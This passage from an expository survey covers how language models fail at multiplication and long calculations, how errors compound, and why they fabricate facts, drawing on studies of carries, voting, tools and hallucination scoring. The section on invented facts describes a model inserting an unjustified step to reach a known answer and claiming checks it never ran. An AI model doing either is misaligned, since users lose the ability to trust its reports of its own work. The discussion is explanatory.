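This suggested a repair to Bai and colleagues. They returned to ordinary training, without written steps, but also required the network to predict the column total with its carry at each digit of the answer. The same two-layer design then reached 99% accuracy. So the network had enough capacity for the method, but ordinary training did not produce it. The repair works only because someone who already knows long multiplication chose the right intermediate quantity, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to this task.

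One explanation for the difficulty is a "long-range dependency", meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that the distance comes from writing the digits in a line. Wei laid out the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 adjustable values, trained on numbers of two to six bits, made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 decimal digits.

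The result is striking, but the grid already contains every digit product, and the training supplied the correct next state at each step. Five other designs, including the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei argues convincingly that multiplication isn't intrinsically a long-distance problem, but it remains one for a language model that has to produce the digits one after another without writing out intermediate steps.

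Bai's under-1% score comes from small networks trained only on multiplication problems, not from commercial models. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, says that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication. The paper itself cites earlier failures by GPT-4 and a large Llama model, but notes that newer commercial models do solve such problems, perhaps with tools. These models can also write out the steps, as GPT-5's token counts suggest. The score shows what a network learns from bare questions and answers, and is weak evidence about a model that can write out steps such as 48, 360 and 408.

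### Wrong digits of the right parity

Wen and colleagues traced the wrong digits in models' sums to a noisy estimate of the carry potential. Long multiplication ends in an addition, so the same explanation might apply to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this on 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The set included every product of one- and two-digit numbers and random samples of the larger sizes. Five small open models had to complete prompts such as "12 × 34 =" in at most ten tokens, which left no room to write out intermediate steps.

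| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Wen's formula for errors in addition did not fit multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, they got an R² of −1.74, so a flat line at the average error rate would have predicted the errors better. The errors were spread across the whole range of carry potentials rather than clustered near whole numbers. That range is also much wider than in addition. The potential stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers, but reaches 17 in the tens column of 99 × 99. Still, products without any carries were generally easier, and accuracy fell as more columns had a carry.

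Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern. It got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct one, such as a 4 or 8 in place of a 6. Chance would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. Off-by-one errors, which dominate Qwen3-4B's addition errors, always change the parity, so they can account for at most 7.3% of these wrong digits.

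One reason may be that the parity of a tens digit is easier to compute than the digit itself. It depends on the carry from the units and on whether each digit of the two factors is odd or even, but not on the exact size of the tens digits. Bolton and colleagues favour the explanation that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. Their study did not look inside the models, but Bai's successful network offers some support, since the main direction in its final layer separated even digits from odd ones.

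Multiplication errors do not always follow this pattern. Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.2-3B preserved parity about as often as chance would predict. Tokenization does not seem to be the reason, because Gemma already reads single digits, and putting spaces between the digits did not produce the effect in Llama, which otherwise groups up to three digits in a token. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate to show the effect. Inaccuracy can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit multiplications right but still preserved parity in 91% of its wrong hundreds digits. Even in Qwen, the effect disappears further left. At the ten-thousands digit, 64% of errors were off by one, which changes parity, and at the hundred-thousands digit 85% were, though there were far fewer errors in these columns.

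Larger models make errors that look more like slips in a procedure. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested the Qwen2.5 models on every product up to 99 × 99. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, made 4,412 errors, 58% of which were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. The largest, with 72 billion, made 141 errors, 90% of which were off in this way. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 1006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. Smaller models also did better on products that appear more often in a large collection of web text, but this link almost disappeared in the largest models. Sato concludes that models move from memorised answers towards rules as they grow. The weakening link with web text is good evidence for that. The misses by multiples of ten are weaker evidence, because they show only that the units digit was right, and that is the easiest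 digit to get right in any product.

### The same product as numerals, words, images and sound

Models are now often given arithmetic in a screenshot or a spoken question, where a wrong answer could come from misreading the numbers or from miscalculating. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, separated these two causes. They presented 10,000 multiplication problems as text, as images and, where a model accepted it, as audio, and also wrote numbers out in words. When the models only had to read the numbers, they were right more than 99% of the time in every form. Their accuracy at multiplying the same numbers still fell steeply as the numbers got larger.

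To measure difficulty, Balter and colleagues multiplied the total number of digits in the question by the number of non-zero digits. This "load" is 16 for 47 × 36, since all four digits are non-zero, and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. It ignores carries, but it predicted the results about as well as measures that count them. The curves they fitted to each model's results on numerals imply these accuracies for numbers without zeros:

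| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | Load at 50% accuracy, numerals | Load at 50% accuracy, image of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | over 99% | 68% | under 1% | 69 | 61 |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% | 70 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% | 74 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% | 53 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% | 53 | 53 |

The way the question was presented affected some models' results, most of all Grok 4.20's when the numbers were written as words in an image, but three of the five models in the table hardly changed. Audio made little difference to the two models that received it. For most models, therefore, the difficulty is in multiplying the numbers rather than reading them.

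Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it made no errors up to a load of 100. Balter and colleagues extended the test for it, and errors began only near 360, the load of a ten-digit product such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. Gemini took more than an hour on each form of the test, where other models took minutes, and produced at least ten times as many tokens. This fits Kreitner's results, in which the models that can multiply large numbers are the ones that produce long working.

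Balter and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to follow one particular method, such as working by columns or splitting 47 × 36 into 40 × 36 and 7 × 36. Of the 235 answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse, 230 became wrong. But training on the style of worked solutions, without any particular method, did similar harm, so the methods themselves may not be the cause. When the researchers examined the wrong answers, they found no dropped carries but repeatedly found a missing partial product, an error that can't occur in addition because addition has no partial products.

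### From *Faith and Fate* to later models

Much of the argument about multiplication goes back to *Faith and Fate*. In early 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every written step.

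From this they concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not learn a general procedure. Two other findings supported this conclusion. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. Also, when the models correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the answers came after written steps with at least one error, so those steps could not fully explain the answers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among those who have used failures at multiplication to support a broader case against language models.

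The conclusion has held up fairly well for training on a narrow set of examples, and Bai's failed network is another example, but it is out of date as a description of what language models can do. The largest problems in *Faith and Fate* multiplied two five-digit numbers. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) posed ten problems of that size three times each. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got all 30 answers right, and DeepSeek-V3 got 28. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made no errors at this size, and GPT-5 with maximal reasoning got 97.8% of Kreitner's products right, many of which had longer factors.

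Models that answer at once have improved too, though their errors still begin at small numbers. Sato told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the integer and gave it products in order of their larger factor. It got every one right up to 126 × 126. Its first error was on 127 × 82, where it got the middle digit wrong, answering 10314 instead of 10414.

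## Long calculations: how errors accumulate, and what checking and tools change

Models can multiply long numbers accurately when they write out many steps, but each added step is another chance to make a mistake. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this point to argue against language models in general, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models, which include today's main language models, generate each token from the ones before it.

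### The half-success length

LeCun's argument treats an answer as a chain of steps. Suppose that each step fails with probability e, regardless of the others, and that one failure ruins the answer. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is then

(1 − e)^n

which has the same form as the formula that Bie and colleagues used for close carries. With 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For any e above zero, the chance falls towards zero as the chain gets longer.

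To find the length at which success falls to one half, set (1 − e)^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms. This gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.5), and so

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e)

For small e, this is about 0.69/e. Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 gives the length at which the model succeeds 99 times in 100.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
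| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the half-success length ten times longer. However, a user who needs to be nearly certain of the result can rely only on chains about one sixty-ninth of the half-success length, as the last column shows.

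### Whether a mistake is final

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption".

GPT-5's multiplication results suggest that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. If every bad token ruined the answer, GPT-5's long working in the test by Kreitner and colleagues could have contained only about one bad token in 400,000. It seems more likely that many tokens hardly affect the answer, or that the model corrects some of its mistakes.

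In the discussion below *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern points out that a model can put down a wrong answer in its written working, revise it and finish with the right one, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that at each step a model on the right track leaves it with probability e, and a model off the track returns with probability r. In a long run, the chance of being on track then settles at r/(r + e) instead of falling to zero. If e is 1% and r is 10%, it settles at 91%, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

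*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the decline formally, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable when the text has to match a fixed string exactly, but it describes a calculation poorly when only the final answer counts.

LeCun's defenders also have an argument that does not assume that errors are independent. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, which rarely contains the kinds of mistakes the model makes. One defender in the same discussion gave the example of a model that analyses a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it was not. The model then continues as if this were true, and its text moves further from anything it learned from. The defender thought that fixing this would require a vast collection of models' mistakes with corrections, which nobody was likely to write.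 Reinforcement learning has since provided a partial substitute, because the model learns from its own attempts, including those with mistakes.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a constant error rate. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct text is roughly

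(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_non, the error rate for ordinary tokens, is close to zero. If k stops growing at some length, the risk almost stops growing too. This may be true of an essay, but it helps much less with arithmetic. Longer sums have proportionally more close carries, so the number of risky points keeps growing and the decline is still exponential, only slower. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together.

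Measured accuracy follows LeCun's curve on some tasks but not others. In one set of tasks in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model had a fitted accuracy of 86.3% per step. The formula then gives a half-success length of 4.7 steps, which is about where the model's measured accuracy crossed 50%. Accuracy at counting follows a very different curve. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one leading model counted lists of up to 317 items with only a few isolated errors, then failed on slightly longer ones. Across 294 sets of measurements, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% when the list grew only a tenth longer than one the model could still count. With a constant error rate, that drop would require a list about seven times as long. These models seem to reach a limit instead of accumulating errors. The limit also depends on the format.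 One model could count up to 89 copies of the letter a when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Low accuracy on a long task doesn't by itself show that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that completes a single software repair 80% of the time. If the repairs are independent, it should complete four in a row about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, independent errors can't explain the gap, and something in the run must be making the later repairs harder.

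Sinha and colleagues looked for such an effect in a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "river" is 17 and "stone" is −4, the correct totals are 17 and then 13. The task requires no planning or factual knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps.

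When the models did not write out their working, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate did not hold.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Small models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the text by itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total came before, so an inherited wrong total does not explain this drop. Much larger models,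 including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still did worse when it contained errors. One possible reason is that language models tend to continue patterns in their input, including patterns of mistakes.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this kind of growth. If a step with no errors before it fails with probability q, and c measures the effect of earlier errors, the chance of failure at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t − 1). If q is 0.1% and c is 0.01, the error rate is 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. These values are illustrative, since nobody has fitted the formula to data.

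*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that the effect depends on what the model has to keep track of. In 20 runs of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, numbered each record in a ledger, added two integers and flagged any code it had already seen. It made no numbering mistakes in the 8,000 steps, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

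Serval then repeated the experiment and raised one record number in the model's own history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a program supplied the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. This failure differs from self-conditioning because the model still adds 1 correctly but does not correct the number it starts from. The fix required a program that already had the right count.

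In longer jobs, failure can be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how much text the model had to keep in view.

### What reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that they no longer see their working from earlier turns and do not refer to their earlier answers when working through a new turn. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models without reasoning, but this is possible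 only when later steps do not need the older ones.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. The reasoning models of 2025 did far better. The last column below gives the error rate per word that LeCun's formula would imply:

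| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

Reasoning reduces the accumulation of errors but does not eliminate it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which items were equivalent from chains of statements such as "A is equivalent to B". Two DeepSeek models without reasoning were wrong more than 90% of the time on the largest problems. The best reasoning results had error rates below 1%, but the rate still rose slowly as the chains grew. Kreitner and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when a calculation combined several operations. GPT-5 with maximal reasoning rarely failed at a single sum or product, but it got 73.8%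 of averages and 34.4% of standard deviations right to 15 significant digits. A standard deviation requires an average, then differences, squares, a sum, a division and a square root.

### Voting and checking

Another way to reduce errors is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. How well this works depends on whether the wrong answers agree with one another. The table shows how often the right answer wins an outright majority in two cases, if the attempts are independent:

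| Attempts | Model is right 80% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% |

In the last column, voting lowers accuracy because the shared mistake is more common than the right answer. If the same model's wrong answers were all different, the right answer would only have to appear twice to win, which would happen about 97% of the time with 11 attempts.

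Random slips in a long calculation rarely produce the same wrong number twice, so voting across several attempts should remove most of them. It would not remove a mistake that the network makes every time, because randomness enters only when a token is chosen, after the scores are computed. If the network estimates a carry potential of 0.999 as clearly above 1, it will probably write the same wrong digit on every attempt. Misreading the question can also lead every attempt to the same wrong answer.

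Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting across several attempts raised a model's score on grade-school word problems by 17.9 percentage points. They attribute the gain to errors that differ between attempts, and they expect no such gain when the model lacks a fact. They acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

Voting at every step can make a long calculation much more reliable than the formula for a single chain suggests. If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, a majority vote of three attempts is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. Sinha and colleagues tried voting at each turn with Gemma 3 12B, giving the extra attempts as many tokens as written working would have used. Voting helped only slightly, far less than written working, so the model's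 errors were evidently not independent.

Asking a model to check itself had mixed results too. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before adding to it, Gemma 3 models that wrote out their working did better in the early turns, but the checks made them reach their input limit sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that models almost never gave a correct answer after giving a wrong one in the same reply. That finding doesn't cover revisions a reasoning model may make before it answers.

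### Calculators and programs

A calculator replaces hundreds of error-prone steps with one exact operation, but the model still has to decide what to calculate and what to do with the result. Mohsenvand proved that if a system's arithmetic is always exact, a wrong final answer can come only from putting the wrong numbers into a calculation or combining the results wrongly. Such errors were common in an early test of GPT-4.

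For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 new problems in science and mathematics, at school and university level. Davis wrote 32 numerical problems with deliberately arbitrary details and 53 that needed no calculation. Aaronson wrote 20 numerical problems that someone might actually want to solve, such as how long a person who fell into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would have before reaching the singularity. They tested two versions of GPT-4. One could send queries to Wolfram Alpha, a service that does calculations and looks up scientific data, and the other could use Code Interpreter to write and run Python programs. For *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), Davis gave the same problems to OpenAI's first reasoning model, without either plug-in.

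| Problem set | Maximum score | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| No calculation | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guesses would score about 22.6 on the problems that require no calculation, so GPT-4's scores on them are less impressive than they look. Davis and Aaronson ran few tests of GPT-4 without plug-ins, so the scores do not measure how much the plug-ins helped.

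Most of the failures had little to do with arithmetic, so exact calculation would not have fixed them. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 scored zero on 23 of the 32 arbitrary problems. Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of these to a misunderstood problem or a wrong analysis, and three more to a wrong formula. In one problem, GPT-4 used a non-relativistic formula for a molecule moving at almost the speed of light. In another, both versions got the direction of the force between two atomic nuclei wrong.

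Other failures came from the interaction between GPT-4 and its tools. On a compound-interest problem, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter did the arithmetic itself instead of calling the tool and got it wrong, while GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha used the tool and got the right answer. On another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the correct distance in metres, but GPT-4 failed to convert it to astronomical units in eight more calls. GPT-4 also made 40 unsuccessful calls to find the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without any tool.

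Sometimes the model received the right result and rejected it. One problem was to find the average wavelength of photons with randomly distributed energies. Wavelength is inversely proportional to energy, and the distribution allowed energies arbitrarily close to zero, so the average is infinite. Aaronson reports in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins* that GPT-4 set up the integral correctly and sent it to Wolfram Alpha, which found that it did not converge. GPT-4 treated this as a mistake and tried again several times, although the problem statement included a warning that the answer was not physically plausible.

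o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 even though it lacked the plug-ins, which is strong evidence that setting up the problems was the main difficulty. The solutions had been online since September 2023, but Davis doubts that contamination explains much of the gain. Code would probably have prevented one of o1-preview's remaining errors, a dropped factor of π², but most of the others involved geometry or spatial reasoning. For example, it ignored the Earth's rotation when it worked out where a satellite would pass overhead.

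Newer systems can still fail to call a tool or miscopy its output, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Bie and colleagues' test. Long jobs with many tool calls also require bookkeeping that the tools do not do. Serval describes a 2026 experiment by Pai and Xian in which the model lost track of which round it was in during a sequence of 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cites a 2025 study in which agents that use the web succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history.

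A program can also check an answer, for example by substituting it back into the equation. Mohsenvand planted 200 wrong roots in algebra problems, and the system's checks rejected all of them. But substitution shows only that the answer solves the equation, so it would not have caught GPT-4's use of a non-relativistic formula for the molecule.

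## Invented facts, steps and results

A model that misses a carry has applied a real procedure incorrectly. Models also state things with no basis at all. People usually call this hallucination, but fabrication is a plainer word. We can illustrate its three forms with the stone dropped from 20 metres, which lands at √(2gh), or 19.8 m/s.

A model that picks this formula but ends with 18.9 m/s has only made an arithmetic slip, which anyone can find by redoing the calculation. If the model cites a textbook that does not exist as its source for the formula, it has fabricated a fact, and someone has to look for the book to discover this because redoing the calculation won't reveal it.

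Suppose the model reaches 9.9 m/s through an earlier mistake, has seen that the answer should be 19.8 m/s, and inserts a factor of 2 "for consistency". This is an invented step, a line in a derivation that does not follow from the lines before it. A program that compares final answers accepts the solution because the final number is right, though a university examiner might withhold marks.

The model may also write that it has checked the result by another method when it has not. This statement can be false even when the answer is correct. To catch it, a user needs a record of what the model did, or has to do the check themselves.

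A model can invent facts, steps or results without intending to deceive. It can be hard to tell an invented step from a slip, because the reader sees only the text, not how the model arrived at it.

### Why training produces false facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

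"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation of invented facts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The paper proves that a model trained on error-free text would still tend to write errors, because writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible false statements, we say that the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Then

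error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two halves of the quiz. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes each false statement it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as large. For true statements that the model rejects, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. True statements can account for only a small share of this writing, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be false.

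Suppose a model is asked for a birthday that did not appear in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its quiz error rate is 50%, because the true date, which it wrongly rejects, makes up half the quiz. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%, since all but one of the possible dates are wrong.

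A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because the training text gives people's birthdays. Fabrication therefore results from imitating the training text well, and later training can reduce it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

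How much a model fabricates depends on how many facts it can neither look up in memory nor work out from a pattern. To estimate this, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of text belong to people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthday does not appear in the sample at all. A calibrated model still writes dates for these people, and nearly all of them are wrong. With at least 99% probability,

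error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 19% for a billion examples but only 8% for a million. The bound also explains why models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, since every capital appears many times.

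Rarity in the training data does not explain invented references so well. Authors, journals and universities usually mention a publication several times, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store titles less reliably than a database would. They give a similar explanation for miscounted letters. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

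The theory also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as a statement that could occur in the source documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but it assumes that the training text is free of errors. Real training text contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise models' error rates.

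### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still fabricate after this training because most benchmarks reward it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

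Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 points |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 points |

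o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, with 21.8% of answers right against 20.2%.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not that it is the main cause of fabrication. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions even though OpenAI faced the same benchmarks as other developers. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

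As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose to write the scoring rule into each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated threshold. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Guessing therefore pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold:

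| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. The 2026 version instead gives zero points for a wrong answer and t points for "I don't know", which creates the same incentive.

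Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the rule would change which methods look worthwhile. They took a simple safeguard against fabrication, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models they tried. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised their scores:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | With safeguard |
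|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Do models follow the rule?

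A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) objects that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model can make this estimate.

Models seem to have a rough idea of how likely they are to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low, even without a stated threshold. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39%. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalties for wrong answers rose, even where their own stated confidence implied that they should abstain. Explicitly instructing them to use that confidence made almost no difference.

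Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured models' willingness to abstain separately from their response to the threshold. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Abstention rates alone would therefore have greatly overstated how well the models followed the threshold.

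Moon also gave the models the probability that a particular answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means strictly following the rule, so poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain their failure to follow it. Larger models respond more to the threshold, as Kalai's four did, but not always sensibly. Moon cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

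Penalizing wrong answers during training works better than stating the penalty in the question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models largely ignored penalties in the prompt. It then trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The models learned to abstain, and how cautious they were depended on the penalty. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to whatever penalty applied. This supports the idea that incentives shape fabrication, but also suggests that rewriting benchmark questions won't do much unless developers change how they train models.

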